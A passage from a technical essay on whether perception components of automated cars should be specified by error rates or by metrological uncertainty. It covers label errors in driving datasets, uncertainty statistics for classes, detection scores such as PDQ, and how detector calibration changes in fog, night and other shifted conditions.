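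A sceptic can see the 0.95 and dispute it, which is harder when an argument only asserts that each step holds. But the number may still be wrong, and engineers can introduce more errors when they combine the numbers. Several of the formulas assume that the evidence is independent. Herd, Kelly and colleagues admit that this is often untrue, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset. Combining those metrics as independent evidence would make the uncertainty too small. Herd, Kelly and colleagues also report that few practitioners use such methods, mainly because the methods take more effort and come with too little guidance.

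### Narrow intervals for the wrong population

Suppose engineers test a detector on a million pedestrians in summer and it misses 2,000. The upper bound on its miss rate is 0.21%, below the limit of 0.5%. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in winter, and one pedestrian in ten appears in winter, the true miss rate over the year is 0.68%.

CUBICS can expose such a difference if somebody has listed winter as a situation and the car recognises it. Wrong weather labels can undo this benefit. If the labels put 1% of the people from clear days into the category for fog at dawn or dusk, estimated recall there would rise from 25% to 51%. The estimate would be less accurate, yet its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Splitting the evidence between situations could have the same effect if the car assigned a 1% probability of fog to every clear day. Herd and colleagues tested such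 errors and concluded that they mainly blur the differences between situations and do not produce false precision. That is reasonable for situations with plenty of data but too optimistic for the foggy case.

Herd and colleagues are more cautious about situations that nobody has listed. The overall estimate ignores these, a limitation they say every scenario-based method shares. Listing more situations soon leaves too little data for each one. Ten features with three values each would give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the validation images. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations, but leave this to future work.

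Changes over time are another problem, because CUBICS gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose an update rule that reacts faster. Their monitor checks ten images at a time and records a violation for every image in which the detector misses at least half of the cones. Belief in the detector's performance then drops at once and recovers slowly. This deliberately departs from Bayes' rule because, they argue, a violation needs a prompt response. The monitor worked in a simulator, where the true positions of the cones were available, but a car on the road would need another way to identify missed cones.

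### Compared with a laboratory's uncertainty budget

Under the GUM, a laboratory should assess every source of uncertainty that it recognises, and error rates with discounts partly meet this requirement. The interval for a miss rate is a Type A evaluation, and a discount for poor coverage resembles a Type B evaluation because it draws on other knowledge. As with the laser meter's offset, more data of the same kind cannot remove the uncertainty due to poor coverage. If coverage is 99%, the uncertainty cannot fall below 0.01, and even a million images count as fewer than 200, which is too few to confirm a limit of 0.5%. The engineers would have to improve the coverage first.

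But the technician's 3 mm was a possible error in the distance, in the same unit. A coverage of 99% means the dataset lacks one in a hundred combinations of conditions, which does not indicate how far the recall might be wrong. The discount is the same whether the missing combination is fog at dawn or a cloudy afternoon. The discount also widens the interval in both directions. In Herd and Burton's example, the upper limit rises from 99% to 100% as coverage gets worse, although missing data from difficult conditions should make a high recall less plausible.

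The calculations omit some recognised sources of uncertainty. Burton and Herd name labelling errors as a weakness of the data, but the construction-sign example has no term for them. If five of the ten apparent misses were mislabelled images, the recall would be 98.9% instead of 97.9%. This shift is almost as large as the margin due to the number of images.

CUBICS comes closer to the GUM's approach, because it measures directly how much fog changes recall. Engineers can then combine this effect with the frequency of fog, much as the technician combined components in millimetres. This works only for conditions in the data, and for the rest they still have to choose a prior.

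## Do the reasons from metrology apply to classes and detected objects?

The GUM tells laboratories to report an uncertainty because they cannot know the error of a result. Engineers who test a perception component seem able to count its errors, because every test image comes with labels that they can compare with the outputs. If this count is trustworthy, one of metrology's reasons for giving up on accuracy does not apply to perception tests. The proposal to specify uncertainty also assumes that a class such as "pedestrian" can have a spread of plausible values, as a distance can. The official vocabulary of metrology gives some reason to doubt this.

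### Labels as reference values

A label serves as the reference in a test, like the 1,000 g weight an inspector uses to check a shop scale. As ISO/IEC explain in its introduction, the draft fourth edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology defines measurement error, accuracy and trueness using reference values, of which true values are only one kind. Under this definition, the difference between the distance a detector reports and the labelled distance would officially be an error, even though nobody knows the exact distance.

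But the inspector can ignore the weight's uncertainty only because it is much smaller than the permitted error. Likewise, a tester can ignore label errors in a perception test only if they are much rarer than the errors the component is allowed to make.

### How often labels are wrong

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four well-known datasets. Two of these, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. Over three rounds, annotators marked every object that might belong to a given class. Others drew a box around each mark, and at least 11 people then chose the object's class. The shares of their votes form a soft label, which is a probability for each class. The comparison with the original labels gave these error rates, as percentages of the number of original labels:

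| Dataset and objects | Missing | Box in the wrong place | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, large and clear objects | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, large and clear objects | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The error rate in the first row is misleadingly high, because Penquitt and colleagues counted objects in KITTI's "don't care" regions as missing, although the original annotators had deliberately left them without boxes. The two rows for large and clear objects include only objects at least 40 pixels high with a soft label of at least 0.8. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a 1.7-metre adult is 40 pixels high at a distance of about 31 metres. The rates in these two rows are somewhat too low, because the errors for large objects are divided by the number of labels of all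 sizes.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Another group relabelled a selection of KITTI images for *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026). They added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41 as erroneous.

Software cannot yet find label errors reliably. The methods in the 2025 study missed up to 66% of the errors. The best method in the 2026 study was also the simplest. It took a detector's unmatched boxes and checked the most confident ones first. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the label errors, and 72% of its alarms were false.

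The new labels have errors too. When experts checked them, 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% of those in KITTI still had no label. Between 3% and 5% of the labelled objects had the wrong class, which was no better than in the original datasets.

A laboratory can trace its reference weight through a chain of increasingly accurate standards, but the chain for an image label ends with experts who look at the same image as the other annotators. If the image contains no sign of a pedestrian in dark clothes, additional annotators will not find the pedestrian. Engineers then need another source of information, such as a laser scan or a test track with dummies at known positions.

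### Agreement between annotators

People who publish datasets often report how well their annotators agree. A common measure is kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, kappa was 0.824 overall, 0.783 for small objects and 0.963 for large ones. The boxes that different annotators drew around the same object had an average IoU of 0.887. A box 100 pixels wide has about the same IoU with a copy of itself shifted sideways by 6 pixels.

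High agreement does not guarantee correct labels. *BMD-45* (2026) describes a dataset of vehicles filmed by traffic cameras. Three to nine people labelled each image, and kappa for the vehicle classes was about 0.86. With five annotators, the majority matched the final class in 98.2% of cases. A comparison of these consensus labels with experts' labels gave 78.4% matches, 5.9% false boxes and 15.7% missing boxes, so the consensus lacked about 17% of the vehicles that the experts had labelled (15.7 out of 94.1). Kappa was high despite these omissions because it only covers the classes of vehicles that have a box, and several people can overlook the same distant motorcycle. In the terms of ISO 5725, the labels were precise but not true, like the readings of the laser meter that were always 5 mm too long.

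Annotators can also share a bias. Penquitt and colleagues showed their annotators a suggested class for each object, and checked the effect by asking other people without a suggestion. In one group of everyday photographs, which showed kitchen objects, suggesting a class raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the effect to 7.2 points, much as a laboratory corrects for the known offset of a meter. There was no such bias in KITTI.

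The soft labels are themselves estimates from a small number of votes. In the 2025 study, 11 answers to the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" gave a probability with a 95% interval 0.41 wide on average. The final labels used about 48 answers per object, which took two minutes of work, and the interval was still 0.24 wide.

### What label errors do to a miss rate

Missing labels can make a detector look much safer than it is. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and 36 of them have no label, which is roughly the rate for large and clear objects in Cityscapes. The detector misses two of the 964 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is 0.2%. The pedestrians the annotators overlooked are probably hard to see, so suppose the detector misses half of them. Its true miss rate is then 20 in 1,000, or 2%, about ten times the measured rate. The 18 unlabelled pedestrians it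 found count as false alarms.

Erroneous boxes have the opposite effect. A perfect detector would appear to miss 7% of pedestrians if 7% of the boxes contained no pedestrian, which is about the share removed in the relabelled KITTI images. Adding more test images with labels of the same quality would not correct either figure.

Penquitt and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels affects the scores of existing detectors. On the everyday photographs, the new labels lowered mean average precision by a few percentage points and hardly changed the order of the detectors. On KITTI, RT-DETR's score fell from 78.5% to 27.3%, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. This reversed the order of the two detectors, although Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable. Much of RT-DETR's fall probably comes from the "don't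 care" regions. RT-DETR was also trained on KITTI's original labels, and may have learned to ignore the kinds of object that KITTI's annotators left out.

Whether engineers can treat labels as a reference therefore depends on the limit they want to check. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss a sign in one image out of ten. Labels with an error rate of 1% or 2% are good enough to test that limit, but not to confirm a miss rate of 0.5%. Even stricter limits would need far better labels than those of any dataset described here.

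There are no labels in operation. Later detections sometimes reveal an earlier mistake, for example when a pedestrian missed at 60 metres is detected at 30 metres, but the error of an output is unknown when the car must act on it. The GUM's argument that error is unknown therefore applies unchanged in operation, but it does not apply to the test, where engineers know the error about as well as they know the labels.

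### Measurement and examination

Metrology's remedy may not suit a class even where the true state is unknown, because a class is a nominal property and so has no magnitude. In the current, third edition of the vocabulary, a note to the definition of measurement reads "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". The vocabulary calls finding out such a property "examination". According to another note, the result of an examination has an uncertainty, but not a measurement uncertainty.

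Metrologists disagree about this rule, according to *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, National Physical Laboratory, UK, 2025). Publications from the national laboratories of the United States and New Zealand support applying the word "measurement" to classes as well. A comment on the draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, in a collection published by BIPM, proposed defining a quantity as any property whose instances can be compared by ratio, order or equivalence. A class would then be a quantity, because two objects either belong to the same class or do not, and the vocabulary would need no separate chapter on nominal properties. The working group rejected the proposal because the idea of a "nominal quantity" contradicts "a century-long tradition".

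The draft keeps the old definition of measurement but adds a chapter with 20 entries on nominal properties, including examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability. Most of the 20 entries come from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories, which often have to determine properties without a magnitude, such as blood group. JCGM had hoped to finalise a new definition of examination uncertainty, but that definition depended on the disputed definition of measurement uncertainty, so the vocabulary group kept the one from the clinical vocabulary. ISO's ballot on the draft closed on 14 July 2026.

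By either edition's definitions, Czarnecki and Salay were wrong to call the label "pedestrian" a measurement result. The mistake has little effect on their proposal, because in both editions the result of an examination has an uncertainty. The proposal would have a serious problem only if nobody could define the spread of a class.

### A probability for each class

A laboratory can describe its knowledge of a distance by a probability density over all possible lengths. For a class, Bilson and colleagues instead use a list of probabilities, p₁ to p_K, one for each of the K possible classes. The list adds up to 1 and expresses the whole uncertainty.

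A single figure that corresponds to the standard deviation is harder to find, because a spread seems to require distances between the values, and some metrologists have questioned whether classes have any. Bilson and colleagues use the simplest distance possible, which is 0 between a class and itself and 1 between any two different classes. The expected distance from class k is then

Σ pⱼ (over all classes j other than k) = 1 − p_k

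For the most probable class, this is the probability that the class is wrong. Spread therefore has a meaning for classes, although a limited one.

Bilson and colleagues require a summary figure to be zero only when one class has a probability of 1, and to be greatest when all classes are equally probable. They scale the greatest value to 1 and compare seven statistics that satisfy these conditions. Three of them are

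variation ratio = 1 − (K p̂ − 1) / (K − 1)

entropy = −Σ p_k log_K p_k

coefficient of nominal variation = 1 − √[(K Σ p_k² − 1) / (K − 1)]

where p̂ is the largest probability. The variation ratio is the expected distance from the most probable class, multiplied by K / (K − 1). Entropy is the measure that Czarnecki uses for model uncertainty, but with a logarithm to base K, so that it never exceeds 1. The coefficient of nominal variation depends on how far the list is from one in which all probabilities are equal. Bilson and colleagues calculated them for three examples:

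| Probabilities | Variation ratio | Entropy | Coefficient of nominal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, then 0.1 five times | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.46, then 0.01 four times | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The variation ratio is the same in the second and third rows because it depends only on the largest probability. The other two statistics are lower in the third row, where two classes share 96% of the probability and the remaining four are almost ruled out. The variation ratio suits someone who will act on the most probable class and needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is 50% in both rows. The other two suit someone who wants to know how many possibilities remain, because they reflect the additional information in the third row.

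The choice of uncertainty measure can decide whether an output is acceptable. If a requirement limits uncertainty to at most 0.55, the output in the first row meets it and the output in the third row does not when uncertainty is measured by the variation ratio. These results are reversed when uncertainty is measured by entropy.

The length of the class list matters too. Suppose a component distinguishes only pedestrians from cyclists and gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so that the normalised entropy is 0.81. Its developers then add four classes irrelevant to the scene, such as "tram" and "horse", and the component gives each a probability of zero. The component has no more information about the road than before, but K has increased from 2 to 6 and the normalised entropy falls to 0.31. A supplier could therefore meet a limit on normalised entropy by adding classes. A list can also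 be too short. The probabilities always add up to 1, so when a deer steps onto the road, a component without a class for animals has to divide the probability among its other classes.

### Pedestrian, cyclist or shadow

None of these statistics depends on what the classes are. For example, the output in the third row of the table could give "pedestrian" 0.5 and "cyclist" 0.46, with the rest divided among four kinds of lifeless object. A second output could give "pedestrian" 0.5 and "shadow" 0.46, with the rest again going to lifeless objects. Both have an entropy of 0.50 and a variation ratio of 0.60, but the probability that a person is on the road is 0.96 for the first output and 0.5 for the second.

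A threshold on the uncertainty would treat the two outputs alike. If it rejects both, the car discards one output's nearly certain information that somebody is there. If it accepts both, the planner receives the label "pedestrian" twice, with no indication that in the other case there may be nothing on the road.

The statistics do not reflect this difference because they put every pair of classes at the same distance. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" were instead 0.1 apart and every other pair 1, the expected distance from "pedestrian" would be 0.09 for the first output and 0.50 for the second. But metrology offers no way to determine the 0.1, which depends on the situation, since a cyclist can reach the car's path from much further away than a pedestrian can. A distance is also the same in both directions, whereas mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is far more dangerous than braking for a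 shadow. The engineers need the expected harm of each confusion, which has to come from the hazard analysis.

A simpler solution is to keep the full list and add up the probabilities that matter for the decision, which makes the summary statistics unnecessary. Bilson and colleagues allow the result to be a set of classes with their combined probability, here "pedestrian or cyclist" with 0.96. PURSS widens classes in the same way before it selects a safe action. The requirement can then limit the chance that the component is wrong about whether a person is present.

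### Position and size

Besides a class, a detection gives an object's position, size and speed. These three are quantities, and metrology's methods work for them with little change. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) treat a trained model as a measurement model, which is the GUM's name for the function that connects inputs with a result. They expect the uncertainty about the model itself to be larger for a neural network, which is hard to interpret, than for the usual equation from physics, but it belongs in the uncertainty budget in the same way.

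In an invented example, a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels sees an adult, and the detector draws a box 61 pixels high. An object's distance is

d = f H / h

where f is the focal length, H the person's real height and h the height of the box. For a height of 1.7 metres, the distance is 20.1 metres. Suppose that the standard uncertainty is 3 pixels for the box, or 4.9%, and 0.1 metres for the person's height, or 5.9%. In a product or quotient, the GUM's general rule amounts to adding the squares of the relative uncertainties:

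(u_d / d)² = (u_H / H)² + (u_h / h)²

The result is 7.7%, or 1.5 metres. This is an ordinary uncertainty budget, because the figure for the box could come from repeated measurements and the other figure from statistics about adult heights.

However, the calculation assumes that the class is right. If the person is a child 1.1 metres tall, the same box means a distance of only 13.0 metres, with an uncertainty of 1.3 metres. Suppose the component considers an adult 90% and a child 10% probable. Bilson and colleagues give formulas for a quantity that depends on a class:

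mean = Σ p_k μ_k

variance = Σ p_k (σ_k² + μ_k²) − mean²

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and the standard deviation that apply if the object belongs to class k. Here they give a distance of 19.4 metres with a standard deviation of 2.6 metres. Both numbers are correct, but they are misleading for a driver or a planner. If the distribution were normal, the chance that the person is at most 13 metres away would be 0.7%. It is really about 5%, because there are two groups of plausible distances, one around 20 metres and a smaller one around 13. Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend passing on the full list of class probabilities instead of a summary. A computer can then draw a class at random, draw a distance for that class, and repeat this until the whole distribution emerges.

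So although distance is the part of a detection that fits the GUM best, its uncertainty may be only as reliable as the class probabilities it depends on, which do not fit the GUM as well.

### Objects that produce no output

Before the component can assign a class or a position to an object, it has to establish that the object exists. Existence is a nominal property with two values, yes and no. Where the detector has drawn a box, one probability is enough to express the uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues show that when there are only two possible values, all seven of their statistics depend only on the larger probability.

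A laboratory always produces a result and reports an uncertainty with it, but a detector that misses a pedestrian returns nothing for that pedestrian. No statistic that summarises the detector's outputs can therefore account for the miss.

Chemists have a similar problem when they test water for mercury and find none. They state the detection limit of the method rather than an uncertainty for the missing reading. The vocabulary's third edition defines this limit as the measured value at which the probability of falsely claiming that the substance is absent is β, given a probability α of falsely claiming that it is present. β is a miss rate and α is a false alarm rate. Metrologists therefore use error rates to characterise a procedure that may fail to find something.

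An engineer can turn such a rate into an uncertainty for one particular moment. Suppose that on 10% of approaches to a crossing somebody is on it, and that the detector misses 2% of these people and raises no false alarms. If it reports an empty crossing, the probability that somebody is there after all is

0.1 × 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9) = 0.0022

or about one in 450. This is a perceptual uncertainty in Czarnecki and Salay's sense, but it can only be calculated from a miss rate and from the frequency of pedestrians at the crossing. On this point, defenders of error rates have the better of the argument, since without their figure there would be nothing to put into the formula. The 2% must still be the rate for this crossing in this weather, as Czarnecki and Salay would insist.

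### Scoring the parts together

Because a detection has parts of different kinds, researchers have looked for a score that covers all of them. The best-known attempt is Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ), which Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Probabilistic Object Detection*. For each detected object, PDQ requires a probability for every class and, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to the object. Detectors usually supply the pixel probabilities by giving the corners of the box an uncertainty.

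The label quality Q_L is the probability that the detector gave to the correct class. The spatial quality is

Q_S = exp[−(L_F + L_B)]

L_F is the average of −log p over the object's pixels, where p is the pixel's probability, so it penalises a detector for doubting pixels that do belong to the object. L_B adds up −log(1 − p) over the pixels outside the labelled box that the detector wrongly included, and divides the sum by the number of the object's pixels. If a detector gives every pixel of the object 0.8 and includes nothing else, L_B is zero and Q_S is 0.8. The quality of a detection is the geometric mean of both parts:

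q = √(Q_S Q_L)

The evaluator pairs detections with labelled objects so that the total quality is as high as possible, and then calculates

PDQ = Σ q / (TP + FN + FP)

In PDQ, a missed object or a false alarm adds nothing to the sum but increases the denominator. PDQ has no IoU threshold, so moving a box by one pixel does not suddenly change it from right to wrong. Unlike ordinary average precision, PDQ also penalises a detector for reporting very high confidence in a badly placed box.

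Like most combined scores, PDQ is weak as a safety limit because good results in one part can make up for bad results in another. Suppose ten pedestrians are in view and two detectors raise no false alarms. The first detector finds eight pedestrians and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right class and 0.8 to the right pixels, which gives a quality of 0.85 for each pedestrian found. The second finds all ten but assigns a probability of 0.68 to both the class and the pixels, which gives a quality of 0.68 for each. The first scores 8 × 0.85 / 10 and the second 10 × 0.68 / 10, so both have a PDQ of 0.68, although the first missed two people.

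PDQ does not fully reward well-calibrated probabilities either. Suppose that objects of a certain appearance are pedestrians in 70% of cases and cyclists in the rest. A detector that gives "pedestrian" 0.7 and "cyclist" 0.3 earns an average of 0.7 × √0.7 + 0.3 × √0.3 = 0.750 for the class part of the score. If it gives "pedestrian" 0.84 and "cyclist" 0.16 instead, the average rises to 0.762. Developers who tune a detector for a high PDQ may therefore make its class probabilities less well calibrated.

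The score also depends only on the probability given to the correct class. If the label is "pedestrian", an output that gives "cyclist" 0.46 scores the same as one that gives "shadow" 0.46, as long as both give "pedestrian" the same probability.

Penquitt and colleagues' alternative, Average Similarity, partly avoids this last problem. It works like average precision, but instead of counting a detection as right or wrong, it compares the detector's list of class probabilities with the annotators' soft label. The similarity is

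1 − ½ Σ |p_k − s_k|

where s_k is the share of annotators who chose class k. Suppose that 60% of the annotators took a figure with a bicycle for a pedestrian and 40% for a cyclist. The output with 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.46 for "cyclist" then has a similarity of 0.90, and the one with "shadow" instead of "cyclist" only about 0.5. In the tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, even correctly located detections differed from the soft labels by 25% to 75% on average, depending on the detector.

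Average Similarity does not cover uncertainty about the position of a box, because Penquitt and colleagues had no repeated boxes to estimate it from. The measure also distinguishes between classes only where annotators hesitate between them. If all annotators recognise a pedestrian, both outputs have a similarity of 0.5, even though one is 96% certain of a person.

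## Do a model's uncertainty estimates hold in new conditions?

Class probabilities express the uncertainty about an object only if they are accurate. PURSS relies on them to decide which states are credible, then allows a car only the actions that are safe in all of those states. Engineers can check the probabilities on images like those in the training set, but the car needs them most in conditions unlike any in that set, such as an unusually foggy evening.

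### A formula and a trained network

A camera system can calculate the distance to a pedestrian from d = f H / h, and this formula holds in fog as well as in sunshine. Fog makes the edges of the bounding box harder to place, which increases the uncertainty of its height h, and the formula shows how much this adds to the uncertainty of the distance.

A perception network learns to recognise pedestrians from examples because no formula connects the pixels of an image with the class "pedestrian". It learns how confident to be from the same examples, so where these are sparse, the class and the confidence can both be wrong. Sicking and colleagues contrast this with a machine part, which has to withstand only a few kinds of force. Engineers can test enough combinations of these forces that most situations in use lie between tested ones. An image often consists of a million values, and training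 images cover the possible combinations so thinly that engineers can hardly tell whether a new image lies between them or beyond them.

Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a trained classifier: errors in the training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, the estimates of its parameters, and measurement errors in new inputs. Training data that covers the conditions of use poorly falls under parameter estimates. A classifier that only compares a measured value with a legal limit has no training phase, so it avoids the uncertainty that comes from training. Its measurement model can still be incomplete, as with the laser meter that overestimates distances to dark surfaces, but a physicist can look for the missing term in its formula.

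### How networks produce probabilities

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the softmax score, which a classifier already produces. Engineers often correct it by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw values by a number T before applying softmax. If the raw values are 4 for "pedestrian" and 2 for "cyclist", softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. With T = 2, it gives 0.73 and 0.27. The most probable class stays the same, so temperature scaling does not change the accuracy. Engineers choose the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled images.

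Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through a network many times, switching off randomly chosen parts each time. The average of the results is the probability, and large differences between the runs indicate uncertainty. Deep ensembles instead combine the results of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting values. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a well-known comparison, used 128 dropout runs per photograph and ensembles of ten networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need five times the computing power of one.

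Softmax scores mainly reflect ambiguity in the data, while dropout and ensembles also reflect uncertainty about the network's parameters. But all members of an ensemble usually learn from the same images. If none of those images shows a pedestrian in snow, the networks may all give the same wrong answer. Dropout also doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of model, as Bilson and colleagues point out.

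### Every check needs labels

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the outputs into groups of similar confidence and compares the average confidence c in each group with the share a of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |a_m − c_m|

where n_m is the number of outputs in group m and N the total. Suppose 800 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 200 have a confidence of 0.60 and 50% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

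A classifier can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful, as classifier A in the earlier example showed. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and cross-entropy, avoid this weakness because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. An output with p = 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6, so cross-entropy penalizes confident errors severely.

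A system that rejects doubtful outputs depends most on whether its confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. Ovadia and colleagues test this by discarding outputs below a confidence threshold and calculating the accuracy of the rest. If accuracy does not rise with the threshold, rejecting low-confidence outputs has no benefit.

The uncertainty in a box's position needs a separate check. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) compares stated confidence levels with observed frequencies. For example, a detector's 90% intervals should contain the labelled position nine times in ten. Beemelmanns and colleagues measure calibration error separately for position, size and heading, and repeat the measurements under simulated snow, changed brightness and missing laser beams.

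All of these checks need labels. Sicking and colleagues explain that datasets rarely contain the correct uncertainty for an image, so evaluators have to judge an estimate by the model's errors, which they can only identify with labels. Label mistakes therefore affect measured calibration too. If a detector finds an unlabelled pedestrian with a confidence of 0.95, the evaluator records a confident error. An object that belongs to none of the classes has no correct class, so for such images Ovadia and colleagues could only check whether the confidence was low.

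Engineers still have to label images from new conditions if they specify uncertainty instead of error rates. Once they have labelled enough snowy images to check the calibration in snow, they can also count the missed pedestrians. The calibration helps them judge whether the car could have recognised its doubtful outputs.

### Eighty distortions of a photograph

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets of ordinary photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median and 75th percentile of the ECE across distortions.

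| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Stronger distortions reduced both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates for every method. Temperature scaling worked well for undistorted and slightly distorted images but fell behind dropout and ensembles as the distortion grew.

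These methods are several years old, but the problem persists. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports on a network that was trained on two collections of digits and tested on a third. Its ECE rose from 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points, although the researchers had calibrated it on the first two collections.

### Detectors in fog, snow and darkness

For driving, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested them on other clear images from the same dataset, and on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a second dataset, ACDC. Night was the hardest condition for all five:

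| Detector | Mean average precision, clear | Mean average precision, night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68% | 32% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 67% | 32% | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8n | 60% | 26% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 28% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 28% | 10% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in all four other conditions. The three YOLO detectors lost more than half of their mean average precision at night, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly. Mahin and colleagues conclude that YOLO's confidence remains reliable.

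Missed objects do not affect the ECE, so that conclusion needs qualification. YOLO11m detected 55% of the people in clear weather but only 36% at night. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues criticise detector calibration measures for leaving out missed objects and for depending on the confidence threshold.

The threshold can have a large effect on ECE. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, and 700 are right. Its ECE is 0.2. If the evaluator also includes 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are right, the ECE falls to 0.02, although the detector is still as overconfident about the boxes that a car would use. Differences in ECE between YOLO and the other detectors may therefore partly reflect how many low-confidence boxes each returns.

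An overall ECE can also hide poor results on a rare class. At night, only 13% of YOLO11m's truck detections were right, compared with 67% in clear weather. The night images contained 22 trucks and 2,000 cars, so the cars had far more influence on the ECE.

Another limitation of the comparison is that the weather and the dataset changed together. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, so the foggy images were probably easier in some other respect. Separating the two effects would require clear-weather images from ACDC.

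Earlier results are mixed too. In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), a detector trained on simulated scenes was poorly calibrated on the real street scenes of Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes was much better calibrated. But *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports that when a detector with temperature scaling was tested on distorted images, its average precision fell from 44.0 to 23.9 while its calibration error improved from 14.2 to 12.3. In a second comparison in the same paper, calibration error rose slightly, from 26.4 to 28.2. A change in conditions therefore does not always worsen the calibration of the returned boxes' confidence scores, but engineers cannot tell in advance whether it will.

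### The same fields a year later

The land-cover test by Bilson and colleagues is useful because the place and the satellite stayed the same and only the year changed. Their model used the light reflected in ten spectral bands to classify each pixel as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. They trained it on a tenth of the 189,142 pixels in an image of an area of Scotland taken on 1 June 2020, then tested it on the remaining pixels and on an image taken exactly a year later. They scaled two of the scores so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the overall class frequencies for every pixel.

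| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.2% | 5.7% | 4.7 times |
| Cross-entropy | 0.079 | 0.567 | 7.2 times |
| Brier score | 0.031 | 0.151 | 4.9 times |

All seven uncertainty statistics varied much more in 2021, so the model became less certain. But its estimated certainty was still high overall. For six of the seven statistics, the median was too close to zero to see in the plots.

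A rough calculation shows that the model's confidence fell too little. If the model had stayed calibrated by lowering its confidence on every pixel from 98.8% to 94.3% to match its accuracy, and its errors had been spread evenly over the other three classes, cross-entropy would have increased by a factor of about 3.6. The actual increase was twice as large, which suggests that the model made many of the new errors with high confidence.

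This happened even though the model explicitly included measurement uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues used 25 versions of each image to represent imperfect knowledge of atmospheric haze. But all the training data came from a single day, so they contained no information about how fields differ from one year to the next. Differences between years therefore added to the model's error but not to its stated uncertainty.

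The test was also easier than ordinary mapping. The labels came from existing maps, and Bilson and colleagues kept only pixels that had not changed class for three years and that another classifier had labelled with more than 95% probability. The model would probably make more errors on less clear pixels. The result comes from a simple statistical model and four classes, so the numbers do not apply to a neural network in a car.

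### Do more accurate models know better when they are wrong?

If accuracy and calibration rose and fell together, engineers could use test accuracy as an indirect measure of a model's uncertainty estimates and would need fewer separate tests. Some evidence suggests that they do. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments with photographs, accuracy and calibration declined together, and ensembles were the best at both under strong distortions. In Mahin and colleagues' study, the YOLO detectors were more accurate and better calibrated than Faster R-CNN, which was better than DETR on both measures.

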